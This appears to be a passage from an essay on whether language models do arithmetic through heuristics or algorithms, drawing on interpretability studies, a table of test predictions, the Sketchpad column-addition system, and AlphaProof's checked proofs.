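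The reuse of mechanisms across tasks also has limits. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B can usually find the month six months after August but cannot do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Its addition mechanism is general, but the step that wraps a sum around the calendar evidently does not extend to the same problem in mathematical notation.

### Beckmann and Queloz's middle position

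Beckmann and Queloz argue that models have real but strange forms of understanding. They credit a network with "principled understanding" when it replaces memorised cases with a procedure that generates the answers, as the modular-addition network did. But a large model has room to keep its older, cruder mechanisms too, and all of them run at once. Beckmann and Queloz called this "parallel mechanisms" in an earlier version of their paper. In the newest version, they call it a "motley mix" and are more sceptical about what it means for trust.

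They cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues that separated some of these mechanisms. Removing the weights that matter for only a few inputs made a model worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. Other studies found a circuit that correctly evaluates an argument's form, and other mechanisms that respond to its content and can override the circuit. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument when the premises are absurd.

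They answer critics such as Mitchell with a distinction from psychology between crystallized and fluid intelligence. They grant that models often struggle to discover a new rule while solving a problem, which would take fluid understanding. But they argue that a procedure fixed during training can still be a crystallized form of understanding, even if a critic calls it a template or a heuristic.

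The mixture affects how far a model can be trusted, because you can't tell from a right answer which mechanism produced it. People also use shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. This compares people at their most reflective with a model's default behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against a related mistake, "anthropocentric bias", which includes dismissing a model's capacity because it does not work in a recognisably human way.

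### One neuron at two levels of description

Suppose a neuron fires whenever a sum ends in 4. For 6 + 8, it raises the score of 14, but also of 24 and 34. By itself, it is a heuristic in the sense that Nikankin and colleagues use. Now suppose nine other neurons do the same for the other final digits, and a second group identifies the tens. Together they give the right answer for every sum in their range, so the first neuron is both a heuristic and part of an algorithm.

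Llama has neurons of roughly this kind. Neuron 8409 has a period of 10, so it responds the same way to starting times of 06:00 and 16:00. It identifies a last digit only together with the rest of its group.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system: what it computes, the steps it follows, and the parts that carry them out. A list of heuristic neurons mainly describes the parts, and an algorithm describes the steps, so finding one does not rule out the other. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that every network has a trivial explanation at the lowest level, a record of every operation it performed on an input. The record proves that the input leads to the output but does little to explain why.

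*The Heuristics Hypothesis* acknowledges a similar problem, that almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited, so some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. A pocket calculator also consists of gates that each respond to a simple pattern in a few bits, yet it implements an algorithm. But the hypothesis also predicts that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they fit together, and this can be tested.

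Algorithmic descriptions can also be too loose. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the Clock and Pizza methods as two implementations of one procedure, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. This is more than a relabelling because it led to a new prediction, that most networks need a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which sums wrap around. Going from a modulus of 100 to one of 10,000 should roughly double the number of frequencies. The researchers varied the modulus over several orders of magnitude, and a logarithmic curve fitted the results closely.

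Some disagreements about how a network computes remain even when everyone describes it at the same level. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Many subsets of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and two incompatible algorithms both got perfect scores on the standard intervention test. One response they discuss is to stop looking for a unique explanation and ask only whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it.

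For arithmetic, it may be most useful to ask whether a set of rules covers every case in some range without conflict. A complete table of digit pairs does, so the word "heuristic" fits it much less well than it fits the Othello rule about a move at A4, which sometimes marks the wrong owner.

### Tests that could separate the readings

Reuse across tasks is evidence for an organised method only if the whole arrangement carries over, because a single rule, such as one for answers ending in 8, would also be useful in many tasks. In Llama, groups of neurons with different periods divide the work in the same way for hours, months and weekdays, which is harder to explain as a set of unrelated rules.

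Correct answers on unseen ranges would be stronger evidence, but researchers rarely know which sums were in a language model's training data. Testing very long numbers avoids this problem, since almost no pair of random 30-digit numbers will have appeared there. But a drop in accuracy on long numbers doesn't distinguish heuristics from an exact procedure with a small chance of error at each step, because the accuracy of both would fall. A better test would compare sums made from common groups of digits with sums made from rare ones, keeping the length and the difficulty of the carries equal. A model that uses a single procedure should be about equally accurate on both, while one that uses a bag of heuristics should do worse on the rare groups.

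The third test is whether an account predicts errors and the effects of interventions. The table lists some predictions that follow from the studies and how they turned out.

| Prediction | Study | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months produces February | Feucht and colleagues | Usually held |
| Llama adds months on a 12-month circle | Feucht and colleagues | Failed; it adds ordinary numbers first |
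| Replacing a feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changes 1995 to 1998 | Lindsey and colleagues | Held |
| Addition errors cluster where the carry potential is near a whole number | Wen and colleagues | Held in three models, with the noise fitted to each |
| The same formula predicts errors in multiplication | Bolton and colleagues | Failed |
| The repair for 9.8 and 9.11 also works for 10.9 and 10.11 | Sandoval | Failed |

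The successes mostly come from studies that identified an intermediate quantity the model uses, such as a sum or a carry. Two of the failures came from extending a result to a new operation or a new pair of numbers. Identifying an intermediate quantity can also help with more than one error. We can use the carry potential to predict which of a vast number of untested sums are likely to go wrong, while we learn little about other comparisons from Sandoval's repair.

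These tests don't support a single conclusion about all of arithmetic. Llama's addition looks organised, but the multiplication errors in Qwen3.5-2B, which preserve whether a digit is even or odd, look more like the result of several separate signals that conflict.

### What a single forward pass can show

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, which answered in one forward pass and worked with numbers below 1,000. Researchers chose these conditions because they make a computation easier to isolate. The conditions also favour parallel shortcuts, since a network with a few dozen layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass.

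An experiment by Baeumel and colleagues shows that the limit can appear with only three numbers. GPT-NeoX-20B was good at adding two numbers, but it correctly answered at most 12% of problems with three, such as 75 + 16 − 48. In 62% of these problems, the logit lens detected no more than one of the three numbers reaching the last position. The lens can miss information in other forms, so missing numbers may not be the whole cause of the errors.

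Such a failure does not prove that the model lacks the ability to add and subtract. Philosophers and linguists separate competence, an underlying ability, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that failure is evidence against a competence only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having it. Here, an equally good explanation is that the model can do each operation but has no room to do both in a single pass. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that passing one test does not establish a general ability either.

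Arithmetic is also unusual among the tasks models perform because people already know an exact algorithm for it. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* mentions asking ChatGPT to rephrase survey questions. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program for that task, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to do it with heuristics instead of the algorithm. The essay also includes the caveat that researchers find many simple rules partly because they are easier to find than complex structures, a streetlight effect.

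### Exact procedures made of small written steps

Writing out intermediate results removes much of the limit on how many consecutive steps a model can compute. On 75 + 16 − 48, a model can write 91 and then subtract 48 from it in later passes. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that uses its own text as the memory of an idealised computer. For each step of a program, the transformer reads a fixed number of entries from what it has already written, computes the new values and appends them. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

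In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) built a similar working system from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. A conventional program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. In column addition, these cells hold two digits and a carry, and the model returns one digit of the answer and the next carry. The program writes them down and moves to the next column.

There are 2,446 possible views across all the operations, 242 of them for addition. The model got 12 of the 2,446 right before training and all of them right afterward. Only the three cells can affect a step, so checking every view guarantees that the model's part of the calculation is correct for numbers of any length. Each step is a lookup in a small table, but together the steps carry out the exact method that schools teach. However, the surrounding program handles some of that method, since it determines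 which cells the model reads and controls the outer loops of long division.

Ordinary written reasoning has no such guarantee, because each step can read everything the model wrote before. Mohsenvand proves that for any finite set of tests, one can construct a network that reasons this way and passes every test but makes a mistake on a longer problem. An attention head in this network adds a disturbance that grows with the length of the text until it outweighs the correct answer.

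Large models still do very well under these conditions. Mohsenvand gave 220 problems to ten language models, from the small Qwen3.5-0.8B to large commercial systems, with up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. The problems were sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits.

| System | Correct out of 220 |
|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
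| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, immediate answer | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, written reasoning | 3 |

The three large commercial models made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The small model did worse when it reasoned in writing, so extra steps help only if each one is reliable enough. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each column wrong, independently of the others, it will get a 1,000-digit sum right about 37% of the time. To reach 99%, it must average no more than about one mistake in 100,000 columns. A step can therefore use heuristics and still be part of a reliable procedure, if those heuristics almost never fail on the small problem the step solves.

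Written steps do not guarantee that a model learns addition in the order used in the school method, either. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small models on sums with two kinds of written working. One kind cut training from about 60,000 iterations to 10,000 and the other cut it to 1,000, but the models did not master the digits in order from the units upwards with either kind.

### Computer-checked proofs

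Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search for proofs, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The proofs do not show what happens in a single forward pass, because a model that often guesses wrong can still produce a correct proof if a checker rejects the bad steps and the model tries again. But the problems were new, so the system cannot have memorised their solutions. This fits the claim in *The Heuristics Hypothesis* that networks can combine what they have learned in new ways, and is harder to reconcile with the idea that heuristics fail when a problem is new enough. Formal mathematics is a favourable case, though, because the checker can definitively accept or reject each step, and most unfamiliar situations have no comparable check.

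The essay also predicted that models would become very good at some things while staying bad at others. That has happened, as models have won medals in mathematics competitions but still make mistakes in long addition. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because Karpathy had already described the same unevenness in July 2024, and a model that ran exact procedures for some tasks and had none for others would also be uneven.
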